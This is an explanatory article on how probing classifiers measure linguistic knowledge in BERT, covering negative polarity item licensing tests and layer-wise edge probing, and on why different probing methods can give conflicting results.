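# Probing classifiers for linguistic knowledge in BERT, and why they can contradict each other

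## BERT and the idea of a probing classifier

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the vectors inside a language model. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe predicts well, the vectors carry some information about the property, even though nobody trained the model to output it.

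Much of this work concerns BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), a language model that Google released in October 2018. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of it. The studies disagree about how much grammar BERT learns in training, where in the model that knowledge is located, and whether it affects BERT's predictions. Some of this disagreement is about BERT itself, but a good deal of it is about what a probe score means.

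### What BERT computes

BERT turns text into vectors. A tokenizer first cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) give the example of "flightless", which splits into "flight" and "less", in *BERT*, the paper that introduced the model. For each piece, BERT then adds up three learned vectors, which represent the piece itself, its position, and which of two possible input passages it belongs to, and passes the sum to the first layer.

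Each layer is a Transformer block, a design from 2017 that most language models still use. For each position, self-attention computes a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small network then processes each position separately. The layer outputs one new vector per piece, of the same length as before. The smaller of the two original models, BERT-base, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters; BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. A ten-piece sentence therefore gives 120 layer vectors in BERT-base, plus the ten input vectors. Researchers call these vectors representations.

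Older word embeddings, such as those of word2vec, assign one static vector to each word type, whatever sentence the word appears in (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). But BERT's vector for a word depends on the words to its left and right, so the same word gets a different vector in every new sentence.

BERT learned to compute these vectors from two tasks at once, on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. In masked-word prediction, the training program picks 15% of the pieces at random and BERT has to predict what they were. If the chosen piece is "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the program replaces it with a mask symbol in 80% of cases, replaces it with a random word in 10% ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it alone in the remaining 10%. The last two options matter for probing because they hide which visible words are genuine and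 which BERT will have to predict. Devlin and colleagues argue that BERT must therefore keep a contextual representation of every piece, masked or not.

The other task is next-sentence prediction. BERT receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source text, which is true half the time. The final model is right 97% to 98% of the time. Neither task uses grammatical labels. Any grammatical information in the vectors is there because it helps with these predictions or is a by-product of something that does.

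Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for practical use by adding an output layer for the new task and training all the parameters, including BERT's own, on labelled examples. This changes the vectors BERT produces, so a probe on a fine-tuned model measures a different model from the one Google released.

Devlin and colleagues also tried leaving BERT unchanged and feeding its vectors to a separate network. The task was to find names of people, places and organisations in news text, and the score was F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of finds that are correct. Fine-tuned BERT-base reached 96.4 on the development data. The separate network reached 96.1 from the top four layers joined together, 95.6 from the second-to-last layer and 94.9 from the last. This was an engineering comparison, but the setup is almost a probe, and it shows a difficulty with probes. The same network,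 a two-layer recurrent one with plenty of capacity of its own, scored 91.0 from the input vectors alone, before any of BERT's 12 layers had processed them. Most of the 96.1 therefore did not depend on anything those layers computed.

### One sentence, six terms

Researchers probe for linguistic properties, which this sentence illustrates: "The editor of the papers thanks her assistants."

A word's part of speech is its grammatical class. Here "editor" is a noun, "of" is a preposition and "thanks" is a verb. But "thanks" is a noun in "she sent her thanks", so a part-of-speech tagger has to use context. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit. "The editor of the papers" is a constituent because "she" can replace the whole phrase, and it contains a smaller constituent, "the papers".

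A dependency tree describes the same structure through links between single words. Every word except the main verb, which is the root, attaches to one other word, called its head. "Editor" and "assistants" attach to "thanks" as its subject and object, and "papers" attaches to "editor". Distance in the tree can differ a lot from distance in the sentence. "Papers" is next to "thanks" in the sentence but two links away in the tree, while "editor" is four words away but only one link away.

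Semantic roles describe who does what to whom. The editor is the agent of the thanking and the assistants are its recipients. These roles stay the same in "her assistants get thanks from the editor", although the subject changes. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing, as "the editor" and "her" do on the natural reading.

Finally, a minimal pair is an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in a single respect. "The editor of the papers thanks her assistants" becomes unacceptable if "thank" replaces "thanks", because the verb has to agree with "editor". A model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would give "thank" the higher probability, since "papers" is plural. Researchers can run this test without a probe by comparing the probabilities BERT assigns to the two verbs.

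### The framework

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the method a notation that makes its moving parts visible. There is an original model $f$, which maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$ and which somebody trained on an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$. For BERT, in its masked-word task, $x$ is text with gaps and $\hat{y}$ is a guess at the missing pieces. The representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe $g$ maps that representation to a predicted property $\hat{z}$, say a part of speech. It learns to do so from a probing dataset of inputs with known labels, $\mathcal{D}_P = \{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$, and its score on examples held back from training is

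$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P).$$

Of the four terms inside the brackets, only $f$ is BERT. A sentence such as "BERT scores 95% on parts of speech" leaves out the kind of probe and the data that trained it, and changing either can change the score. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which nobody can say without a baseline, such as a rule that always predicts the most common label, or the same probe on static word embeddings or on a copy of the model with random weights.

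Here is one case worked through. Suppose the label set has 17 parts of speech, the model is BERT-base, and the question is what layer 8 holds about "thanks" in the sentence above. The researcher runs the sentence through BERT once and stores the layer-8 vector $h$ for that word, which is 768 numbers. (If the tokenizer has split a word, some choice is necessary; Devlin and colleagues took the vector of the first piece.) A linear probe then computes, for each of the 17 tags, a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the 17 sums into probabilities:

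$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The matrix $W$ holds 768 × 17 = 13,056 weights and $b$ holds 17 constants, which makes 13,073 parameters, or about one for every 8,400 in BERT. The researcher trains the probe on many words with their correct tags, adjusting $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct tag. BERT's own 110 million parameters are "frozen", meaning that training does not change them. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences not used in training, and repeats the procedure with a new probe for each of the other layers. For a property of two words, such as whether one is the subject of the other, the probe takes two vectors as input.

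A linear probe can separate the tags only with flat boundaries in the 768-dimensional space. Its training problem is convex, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Adding one hidden layer of 768 units allows curved boundaries and raises the parameter count from 13,073 to 603,665. This larger probe may recover information that the linear one misses, but it may also learn more of the task from the labels by itself. Later researchers therefore introduced control tasks, with randomly assigned labels, to measure how much a probe can memorise.

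### Origins

According to Belinkov, the earliest probing studies are perhaps those of Gupta and colleagues (2015) and Köhn, in *What's in an Embedding?* (2015). Both trained classifiers on static word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Köhn objected that researchers had judged embeddings on a narrow set of tasks, mostly word similarity, and only in English. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the idea to the hidden states of a neural translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned without having any built in.

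The word "probe" for such a linear classifier comes from research on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers because the probes take measurements at many places in a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a linear probe fell almost without interruption from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

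That result is stranger than it looks. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the correct label than the layer before did. In information theory this is the data processing inequality: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable tells about another. Information can only shrink with depth, and yet the probes improved. Alain and Bengio resolved the puzzle with a picture of a lion, shown once as a photograph and once as a page of the file's raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let anybody run in time. A linear probe measures how convenient the form of the information is. It does not measure the amount.

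Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed vectors that represent whole sentences. They trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length, whether a given word occurs in it, and which of two given words comes first. They mainly studied a recurrent network that compresses a sentence into one vector and then tries to rebuild the sentence from it. With this network's vectors, the classifier reached 91% accuracy on the word-order task, where guessing gives 50%. With a plain average of word vectors, which discards order by definition, it still reached 70%. Adi and colleagues explained this by the tendency of some English words to come before others, which the classifier could learn because it also received the vectors of the two words in question. A probe can therefore score 20 points above chance on word order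 even when the sentence representation does not record it.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, made the practice more systematic, with ten tasks of 100,000 training sentences each. They took care over leaks. In the task of predicting the tense of the main verb, for example, no target verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe cannot get by on a memorised list of past-tense verbs. Even so, an average of word vectors reached 89.1%, because verbs in one sentence mostly share a tense. They also tested a recurrent encoder with random weights, which received trained word vectors as input but had itself learned nothing, and compared it with the same encoder after training on English-to-French translation:

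| Probing task | Random weights | Trained on translation |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Number of subject | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Depth of syntax tree | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| Sequence of top constituents | 71.8% | 81.9% |

For tense, learning to translate added 0.3 points. Anyone who saw only the 89.5% might well have credited the training with it.

Linear probes are still used on models far larger than BERT. *LPASS* (2025), a study of language models that detect software vulnerabilities, describes the usual set-up similarly, as a linear probe after each layer that predicts a simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

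### What people took the scores to mean

Early researchers interpreted high scores in several ways. Conneau and colleagues wrote that if the tense classifier succeeds, the encoder stores "readable" tense information. Others described high scores as showing the quality of a representation or how extractable a property was, though Belinkov observes that such terms often appeared without precise definitions. In 2018, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema went further and took good probe performance as evidence of how a network does its task. They thought a linear probe tends to pick out features that the network uses, while a more complex probe risks finding features that it does not. Researchers took low scores as a sign that the property was absent, but Adi and colleagues wrote more cautiously that if no classifier can learn to predict a property, the vectors do not encode it, or at least not in a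 useful way.

Behind this vocabulary there are three separate claims.

A property is **decodable** if some probe can predict it from the representation better than a stated baseline. This is a weak claim, and it gets weaker as the probe gets more powerful. As long as BERT's vectors still identify the words of the input sentence and their order, a large enough probe with enough labelled data could learn to parse the sentence from scratch. Mutual information is the extreme case, because it puts no limit on how hard the decoding can be.

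A property is **extractable** if it can be decoded with little effort, whether by a simple probe, from few examples, or with a short description. Extractability is a matter of degree, so it suits comparisons between layers or models better than yes-or-no answers. A low probe score can mislead because a property may be present but hard to extract. When Conneau and colleagues tested which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, probe accuracy was 88.8% on a recurrent encoder with random weights, but only 17.5% after the same encoder was trained to reproduce its input sentences. The trained encoder should have kept the words, since a decoder had to rebuild the sentence from its output, and Conneau and colleagues suggest that it may store them in a complex form that their probe could not easily read. Another possible explanation is that the decoder supplied some words from its own knowledge of the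 language. Adi and colleagues suspected this when word content became harder to recover in their largest encoder while the rebuilt sentences kept improving. The probe score alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Information is **used** if removing or changing it alters the model's own predictions. No probe score can establish this, because the probe only reads stored vectors and plays no part in those predictions. Alain and Bengio pointed out that training directly pushes only the last layer of a classifier toward linear separability, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. The features a linear probe finds may often be ones the model uses, but probing doesn't test this. A test requires an intervention, in which the researcher alters the vectors and runs the rest of the model on them. A low score from a linear probe doesn't show that information is unused, either.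 Information that affects BERT's output must be in the vectors in some form, but BERT's later layers are not linear and may use a form that a linear probe can't read well.

Many apparent contradictions about BERT arise when studies use the same words for different claims. For example, three groups might study whether BERT "encodes" number, meaning whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. One trains a probe with a hidden layer on 100,000 sentences and reports 95% accuracy. Another trains a linear probe on 50 sentences and does barely better than chance. A third removes every direction in BERT's vectors that a linear probe can use to predict number, and finds that BERT still assigns a higher probability to "thanks" than to "thank" after "the editor of the papers". The groups could publish papers with contradictory titles even if all their results were correct.

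Rogers and colleagues report that probes recover parts of speech and syntactic roles from BERT's vectors. They also report that in Ettinger's experiments, BERT's predictions did not change when she shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects. They suggest that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT does not need to rely on it for its tasks. They think the second explanation is more likely, which means that syntax can be decoded from the vectors but, at least for these predictions, is not used. They also warn that different probing methods can lead to contradictory conclusions, so a single test is not enough.

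Careful wording also helps when two studies test the same claim. Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018 and Elazar and colleagues in 2021 both altered representations to see whether language models use what probes find. As Belinkov contrasts their conclusions, both can be true, because the earlier study found that probes can identify features the model uses, and the later one found that they do not always do so.

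## Five tests of one grammatical rule

Two studies of BERT that disagree usually differ in several ways, such as the sentences, the grammatical property and the size of the model, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the method. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) varied only the method in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, applying five tests to one model with one rule of English and one set of sentences.

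### The rule

The rule governs negative polarity items (NPIs), words such as "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain environments. A sentence with an NPI has to meet two conditions. First, it must contain a licensor, an expression such as negation that can make the NPI acceptable. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is fine, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. Second, the NPI must be in the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence where the licensor can have this effect. "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is unacceptable because "any" is outside the scope of the negation.

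The rule is hard because licensors are so varied. "Rarely", "if", "only", "every", superlatives and questions all license "any". A popular theory holds that licensors create environments where a claim about a set implies the same claim about any subset. For example, "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris", but "I have been to France" doesn't imply "I have been to Paris". Warstadt and colleagues point out that this theory does not cover questions or "only", and that linguists have no agreed account of what all licensors share. A model that handles every environment may have learned either a common property or a list of licensors.

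### The sentences

A program generated 136,000 sentences from templates and a vocabulary of more than 1,000 items, with annotations that prevent blatantly implausible combinations of words. The sentences cover two NPIs, "any" and "ever", and nine environments: adverbs such as "rarely", conditionals, "no" before a noun, "not", "only", quantifiers such as "every", embedded questions, simple questions and superlatives. In eight of the nine, the program varied three yes-or-no features independently, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences. Here is one such set, for embedded questions:

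| Licensor | NPI | In scope | Sentence | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery. | yes |
| yes | yes | no | Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. | no |
| yes | no | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors often went to an art gallery. | yes |
| yes | no | no | Those boys often wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. | yes |
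| no | yes | yes | Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery. | no |
| no | yes | no | Those boys ever say that the doctors went to an art gallery. | no |
| no | no | yes | Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery. | yes |
| no | no | no | Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery. | yes |

When a sentence lacks the licensor "whether" or the NPI "ever", a neutral word ("that" or "often", respectively) takes its place, and the scope label describes the position of the replacement. Each set contains five minimal pairs, of which three differ in whether the NPI is present, one in whether the licensor is present, and one in scope.

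Simple questions are the exception because a question has the whole clause in its scope, so the NPI cannot be placed outside it. "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?" is acceptable and "The guy has worked with any teenagers" is not, but there is no further contrast between an NPI inside the scope and one outside it. Simple questions therefore leave four sentences and two pairs.

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 native speakers rate each of 500 sentences on a scale from 1 to 6, and counted 4 or more as acceptable. The ratings agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time. Agreement was higher for "ever" (87.3%) than for "any" (78.3%), probably because "any" has another use, as in "any child knows that", which needs no licensor. Agreement also varied by environment. By majority vote, the raters accepted 97.5% of the sentences labeled acceptable in the embedded-question environment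 but only 55% in the quantifier environment. They also accepted 37.5% of the conditionals labeled unacceptable.

### The five tests

| Test | What the researchers train | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean acceptability | BERT plus an added classifier, on sentences with acceptability labels | The right label for one sentence |
| Absolute minimal pair | Nothing further; same classifier | The right label for both sentences of a pair |
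| Gradient minimal pair | Nothing further; same classifier | A higher score for the acceptable sentence |
| Cloze test | Nothing; BERT as released | A higher probability for the word from the acceptable sentence |
| Feature probing | A small classifier on frozen vectors, with labels for licensor, NPI and scope | The right label for the feature |

The classifier in the first three tests reads BERT-large's last-layer vector for a special marker at the start of the input. Training the classifier also fine-tunes BERT, so these tests measure what a pretrained BERT can learn to judge. The training sentences came either from CoLA, a collection of more than 10,000 example sentences from the linguistics literature, or from the generated data. With the generated data, the researchers could train on the environment being tested, on one other environment, on all nine, or on all except the one being tested.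 The last option tests whether BERT learns licensing as a single property that carries over to an unfamiliar licensor.

The cloze test has BERT fill a gap in a sentence, as it was trained to do. In "Those boys say that the doctors ___ went to an art gallery", BERT should give "often" a higher probability than "ever". The test works only for sentence pairs that differ in one word, so it cannot include scope pairs, in which a word changes position.

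For probing, the researchers froze BERT and trained three classifiers, one per feature. They did this both for plain BERT and for versions they had already fine-tuned on acceptability. No single feature determines whether a sentence is acceptable.

The baseline was a "bag of words", which combines the static GloVe embeddings of the words in a sentence by keeping the largest value in each of the 300 components. This discards word order.

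Warstadt and colleagues scored the acceptability and probing tests with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), because the two labels are not equally common. If $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier labels correctly, $FP$ is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and $FN$ is the number of acceptable ones it rejects, then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

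A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and labels unrelated to the truth have an MCC of 0. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a classifier that accepts every sentence is right for five of the eight. MCC can also mislead. A classifier that rejects every sentence containing "any" or "ever" ignores licensing entirely, but it gets seven of the eight sentences right, with $TP=4$, $TN=3$, $FP=0$ and $FN=1$, for an MCC of $12/\sqrt{240}$, or about 0.77.

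### What each test found

When BERT was trained and tested on the same environment, its acceptability judgments reached an MCC of 1.0 in all nine environments. Human raters agreed less closely with the labels, which suggests that BERT had learned the pattern of the templates as well as, or instead of, the rule of English. The held-out test is more informative, and BERT scored lower on it in every environment. Its MCC stayed above 0.9 for some, including conditionals and sentences with "not", but fell to 0.58 on simple questions.

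The crude classifier would get the same score. Of the four simple-question sentences, it rejects both that contain an NPI and accepts the other two, so $TP=2$, $TN=1$, $FP=0$ and $FN=1$, and the MCC is $2/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.58. Other mixtures of errors could give the same number, but this one is plausible. In the other eight environments, a word such as "whether" or "nicest" marks the licensor, but a simple question differs from the matching statement only in word order, so BERT may have treated the NPI in the question as unlicensed.

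On minimal pairs, BERT's gradient scores were near perfect for all three features. Its absolute scores were also near perfect for pairs that differ in the NPI, but the bag of words did equally well on those. These pairs are easy because only the unacceptable sentence has an NPI, so the crude classifier gets them all right. BERT's absolute scores were lower for licensor and scope pairs, where the acceptable sentence has an NPI too. The bag of words could not have gotten a scope pair right on either measure, because both sentences contain the same words, as in "Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went" and "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went".

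In the cloze test, BERT's accuracy for NPI pairs was between 0.76 and 0.93, depending on the environment. Accuracy for licensor pairs varied much more: it was especially high for conditionals, "not" and "only", and low for quantifiers and superlatives. Some of this variation may have little to do with NPIs. A cloze test on a quantifier compares the probability of "every" with that of a replacement such as "some", and a replacement that is more common in that position can get the higher probability even if BERT registers the NPI later in the sentence. The raters also accepted barely half of the "good" quantifier sentences.

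Probes on plain BERT detected licensors almost perfectly but were inconsistent on scope. A bag-of-words baseline also detected licensors almost perfectly. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that the static embeddings of licensors share some property, most likely because licensors occur near NPIs in ordinary text, and that BERT could succeed by using the same property. Detecting scope requires at least information about word order, and BERT did beat the baseline on that task. Fine-tuning on the generated sentences improved scope detection, although the probes struggled when the held-out environment was adverbs, quantifiers or superlatives. Raters accepted the "acceptable" sentences least often in those three environments. The probe's labels don't depend on acceptability, so odd sentences are only one possible cause of the difficulty.

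Warstadt and colleagues also gave BERT extra training before the tests, either on judging whether one sentence follows from another or on detailed grammatical categories. Neither brought an overall gain. By contrast, Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019) found in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* that training on syntax made a recurrent network's NPI predictions depend more on the licensor. The two results are compatible because that network learned to parse and to predict words at the same time, and from a much smaller corpus.

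### Contradiction or strictness

Suppose a classifier gives the acceptable sentence of a pair a 0.80 probability of being acceptable, and the unacceptable sentence 0.60. It passes the gradient test because it scores the acceptable sentence higher. It fails the absolute test because both probabilities are above 0.5, so it labels both sentences acceptable. Two studies could therefore draw opposite conclusions from these numbers about whether BERT encodes the rule.

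The results are consistent. Any pair that passes the absolute test has one score above the threshold and one below it, so it also passes the gradient test. With the same classifier and pairs, gradient accuracy can therefore never be lower than absolute accuracy. The gradient test is more lenient, so a gap between them is unsurprising.

If scores of 0.80 and 0.60 were typical, moving the threshold to 0.70 would fix the problem. But suppose a second pair gets 0.40 and 0.10. It also passes the gradient test, and it fails the absolute test because the classifier rejects the good sentence. No single threshold separates the good sentence from the bad one in both pairs. Such a classifier can rank two nearly identical sentences, but it could not reliably judge a sentence by itself because its scores are not comparable from one sentence to the next.

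The conflicting results on scope are harder to explain. BERT was nearly perfect on scope pairs by the gradient measure, but probes recovered scope unevenly. This may be partly because the probe's test is stricter, since it has to label single sentences, but the gradient test also used a fine-tuned BERT, while the probe used a frozen one. The probe also had to give a scope label to sentences such as "Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery", which have neither a licensor nor an NPI, so scope does not affect their acceptability. The frozen BERT's vectors could contain enough information about word order and structure for fine-tuning to build on, without representing scope in a form that a small classifier can read. Scope would then be decodable but not very extractable. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it.

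The cloze test is the only one of the five that measures BERT's own predictions without new training. Its low scores for some licensors show that those predictions do not consistently follow the rule. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples can still succeed on the same pairs, so it can be true both that BERT can learn to distinguish these sentences and that its predictions don't reliably distinguish them.

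Warstadt and colleagues conclude that BERT has systematic knowledge of NPI licensing, but this knowledge is uneven across the features and is not categorical. They advise researchers to use several methods, because a single test may be too easy to reveal differences or too hard to reveal a regularity. Rogers and colleagues cite the study in their warning about contradictory conclusions, but most of the disagreements between its tests are milder than contradictions, since few of the tests measure the same thing.

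### What the generated sentences miss

The study covers one phenomenon and two NPIs, and it uses unnatural sentences. Its generated sets also lack sentences in which an NPI comes after its licensor but is outside its scope. Warstadt and colleagues did test their classifiers on 104 handwritten sentences from Wilcox and colleagues, which include this condition. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example. "No managers that respected the guard have had any luck" is acceptable. "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck" is not, although "no" comes before "any", because "no" is inside a clause that describes the managers.

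Without such sentences, a classifier can do well on scope by checking whether a licensor comes first. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018) found that in two recurrent networks, a "no" in the wrong position still made a later "any" or "ever" more expected. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) reports that Warstadt and Bowman later found similar spurious licensing in BERT. Such spurious licensing may also explain why BERT did better on the handwritten sentences after training on CoLA than after training on the generated data, while the reverse held for most of the generated environments.

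### NPIs in other and newer models

Jumelet and colleagues tested whether recurrent language models represent licensing in one general way or separately for each of the same nine environments. They trained linear probes to distinguish licensing from non-licensing contexts, using the vector just before the NPI. Probes trained on all nine environments were 97% accurate. When one environment was left out of training, accuracy on it ranged from 66% for superlatives to 97% for "no".

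They then compared the probe with the model's own output layer, which stores one weight vector for each of 50,000 words. They ranked all the words by how closely their vectors aligned with the probe's weights. The median rank of 11 NPIs was 9, so the direction that the probe found is close to the one that raises the probability of "any" and "ever". This is better evidence than a probe score alone that the model uses the information the probe found, but it is still a comparison of weights and not an intervention. Simple questions again gave the weakest result, with a median rank of 14,124 for a probe trained only on them.

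Next they trained new models on text after removing every sentence with an NPI in one environment. These models still gave NPIs a higher probability in the licensing version of that environment more often than chance, but accuracy dropped, for instance from 80% to 65% for conditionals. Part of the original models' success therefore came from seeing NPIs in that environment during training, and the rest must have carried over from other environments.

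By contrast, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) found no single mechanism for licensing NPIs in Transformers. Kumon and Yanaka copied internal activations between runs on paired sentences in the Pythia and Gemma 3 models to find which components affect the prediction of an NPI. The important components differed across eight constructions. The same method did find a shared mechanism for the link between a word like "who" and the gap it leaves in a clause, so it can detect one. The models and methods differ from those of Jumelet and colleagues, and different components could in principle write to the same final direction.

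Newer models already score close to the maximum on lenient tests in English. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,866 minimal pairs in 33 languages, mostly made by altering natural sentences. All 12 multilingual models tested scored above 98% on the English pairs, while a baseline that only tracks sequences of up to five words scored 62.3%. The benchmark uses gradient scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives the two sentences, so it has the same ceiling problem that Warstadt and colleagues encountered. It leaves out conditionals but covers more NPIs than "any" and "ever", which matters because NPIs differ in the licensors they accept. According to Güven and colleagues, *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy* (DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) found that models do better with NPIs restricted to a few environments than with flexible ones such as "any".

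Different methods can still give different results on these newer models. In *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, Tang (2026) studied twelve open models with up to 9 billion parameters. One prediction was that "only", "the first to" and "regret" would license English "any" more strongly than a Mandarin counterpart. Tang measured how much each context raised the probability of "any" relative to an ordinary phrase such as "those things", then divided this by the effect of negation. The average was 0.35 for "only", 0.54 for "the first to" and 0.25 for "regret", and just 3 of the 11 models that passed an initial check showed the predicted contrast with Mandarin in at least two of the three contexts. Tang also prompted the models to choose the more natural of two sentences. Eight models passed the initial check for this test, and the contrast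 appeared in all eight for "only", seven for "the first to" and six for "regret".

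## Which layers hold which kind of linguistic information

Researchers can train the same kind of probe on every layer of BERT to see where a property is easiest to recover. In the best-known work on this question, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick claimed that the parts of BERT responsible for the steps of older language-processing systems appear in the same order as those steps, from the lower layers to the higher ones. The older systems often worked as a pipeline, in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones labelled names, assigned semantic roles and resolved coreference.

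This claim is true only if the steps happen in order and each step happens in particular layers. The evidence for the order has held up better than the evidence that each step belongs to particular layers.

### Edge probing

The claim rests on a method called edge probing, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced in *What do you learn from context?* To compare very different linguistic tasks with one kind of probe and one kind of score, they rewrote every task as predicting a label for one span of words in a sentence or for the relation between two spans. A parse tree or a set of semantic roles then becomes a list of separate labelled links, or edges.

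| Task | Example, with the spans in brackets | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The editor of the papers [thanks] her assistants. | verb |
| Constituent | [The editor of the papers] thanks her assistants. | noun phrase |
| Dependency | The [editor] of the papers [thanks] her assistants. | subject |
| Named entity | The important thing about [Disney] is that it is a global brand. | organisation |
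| Semantic role | The editor of the papers [thanks] [her assistants]. | the one thanked |
| Coreference | [The editor of the papers] thanks [her] assistants. | same person |
| Semantic proto-role | [It] [endorsed] the White House strategy. | was aware; existed afterwards |
| Relation | The [burst] has been caused by water hammer [pressure]. | cause and effect |

Semantic proto-roles are more detailed than ordinary semantic roles. The probe predicts several attributes of a participant, such as whether they were aware of what was happening, rather than a single label such as "agent".

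The probe combines the vectors inside each span into one vector, using learned weights. It then passes that vector, or both vectors joined together if there are two spans, through a small network with a hidden layer, which gives a yes-or-no prediction for every possible label. BERT stays frozen. Because the probe's input includes only the vectors inside the spans, any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through BERT.

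The probe also receives the correct spans as input. It has to say that "Disney" is an organisation, but it doesn't have to find the name. Edge-probing scores are therefore not comparable with the scores of a full parser or name finder, as Tenney, Xia and colleagues point out. (Some of the datasets also contain artefacts that a probe can exploit.)

They applied the method to BERT and three earlier models that compute vectors in context. Compared with a probe on context-free word vectors, all four did well on syntax but showed fairly small improvements on semantic tasks. On coreference, however, BERT-large beat ELMo, a recurrent model, by 7.4 F1 points. Tenney, Xia and colleagues also found that a weighted mixture of all of BERT's layers scored 1 to 3 F1 points higher on average than the top layer joined to the input vectors. They took this to mean that the most relevant information is in the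 intermediate layers, but had not yet measured where.

### Two statistics for one model

Tenney, Das and Pavlick measured it in two ways, and both start from that mixture of layers, the scalar mix. For task $\tau$ and word piece $i$, the probe's input is

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{l=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(l)} H_i^{(l)},$$

where $H_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at layer $l$ and layer 0 is BERT's input vector. The weights $s_\tau^{(l)}$ are positive and sum to 1, and $\gamma_\tau$ scales the whole sum. The probe learns all of these numbers along with its other parameters. The centre of gravity is the average layer according to the weights:

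$$E_s[l] = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l \cdot s_\tau^{(l)}.$$

If the probe for a task puts most of its weight on high layers, the centre of gravity is high. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 of BERT-large give a value of 12.

The other statistic, the expected layer, depends on scores. The researchers train a series of probes, of which the first may use only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. The gain from layer $l$ is the improvement when the probe gets access to it:

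$$\Delta^{(l)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(l)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(l-1)}),$$

and the expected layer is the average layer according to these gains:

$$E_\Delta[l] = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \cdot \Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^{(l)}}.$$

Here is an invented example with four layers. Suppose the cumulative probes score 0.60, 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90 for layers 0 to 4. The gains are 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 and 0, which add up to 0.30, and the expected layer is

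$$\frac{1 \times 0.20 + 2 \times 0.08 + 3 \times 0.02 + 4 \times 0}{0.30} = 1.4.$$

Suppose another researcher probes each layer of the same model separately and gets scores of 0.60, 0.78, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.87 for layers 0 to 4, so the best single layer is layer 3. If a scalar mix of the five layers learns the weights 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.20, its centre of gravity is 2.5. One paper could therefore place the property at layer 1.4, another at 2.5 and a third at 3, with every measurement correct. The expected layer depends on where the score improves most, so a property that becomes mostly readable in layer 1 and slightly more readable until layer 3 has a low expected layer, even though it is easiest to read at layer 3.

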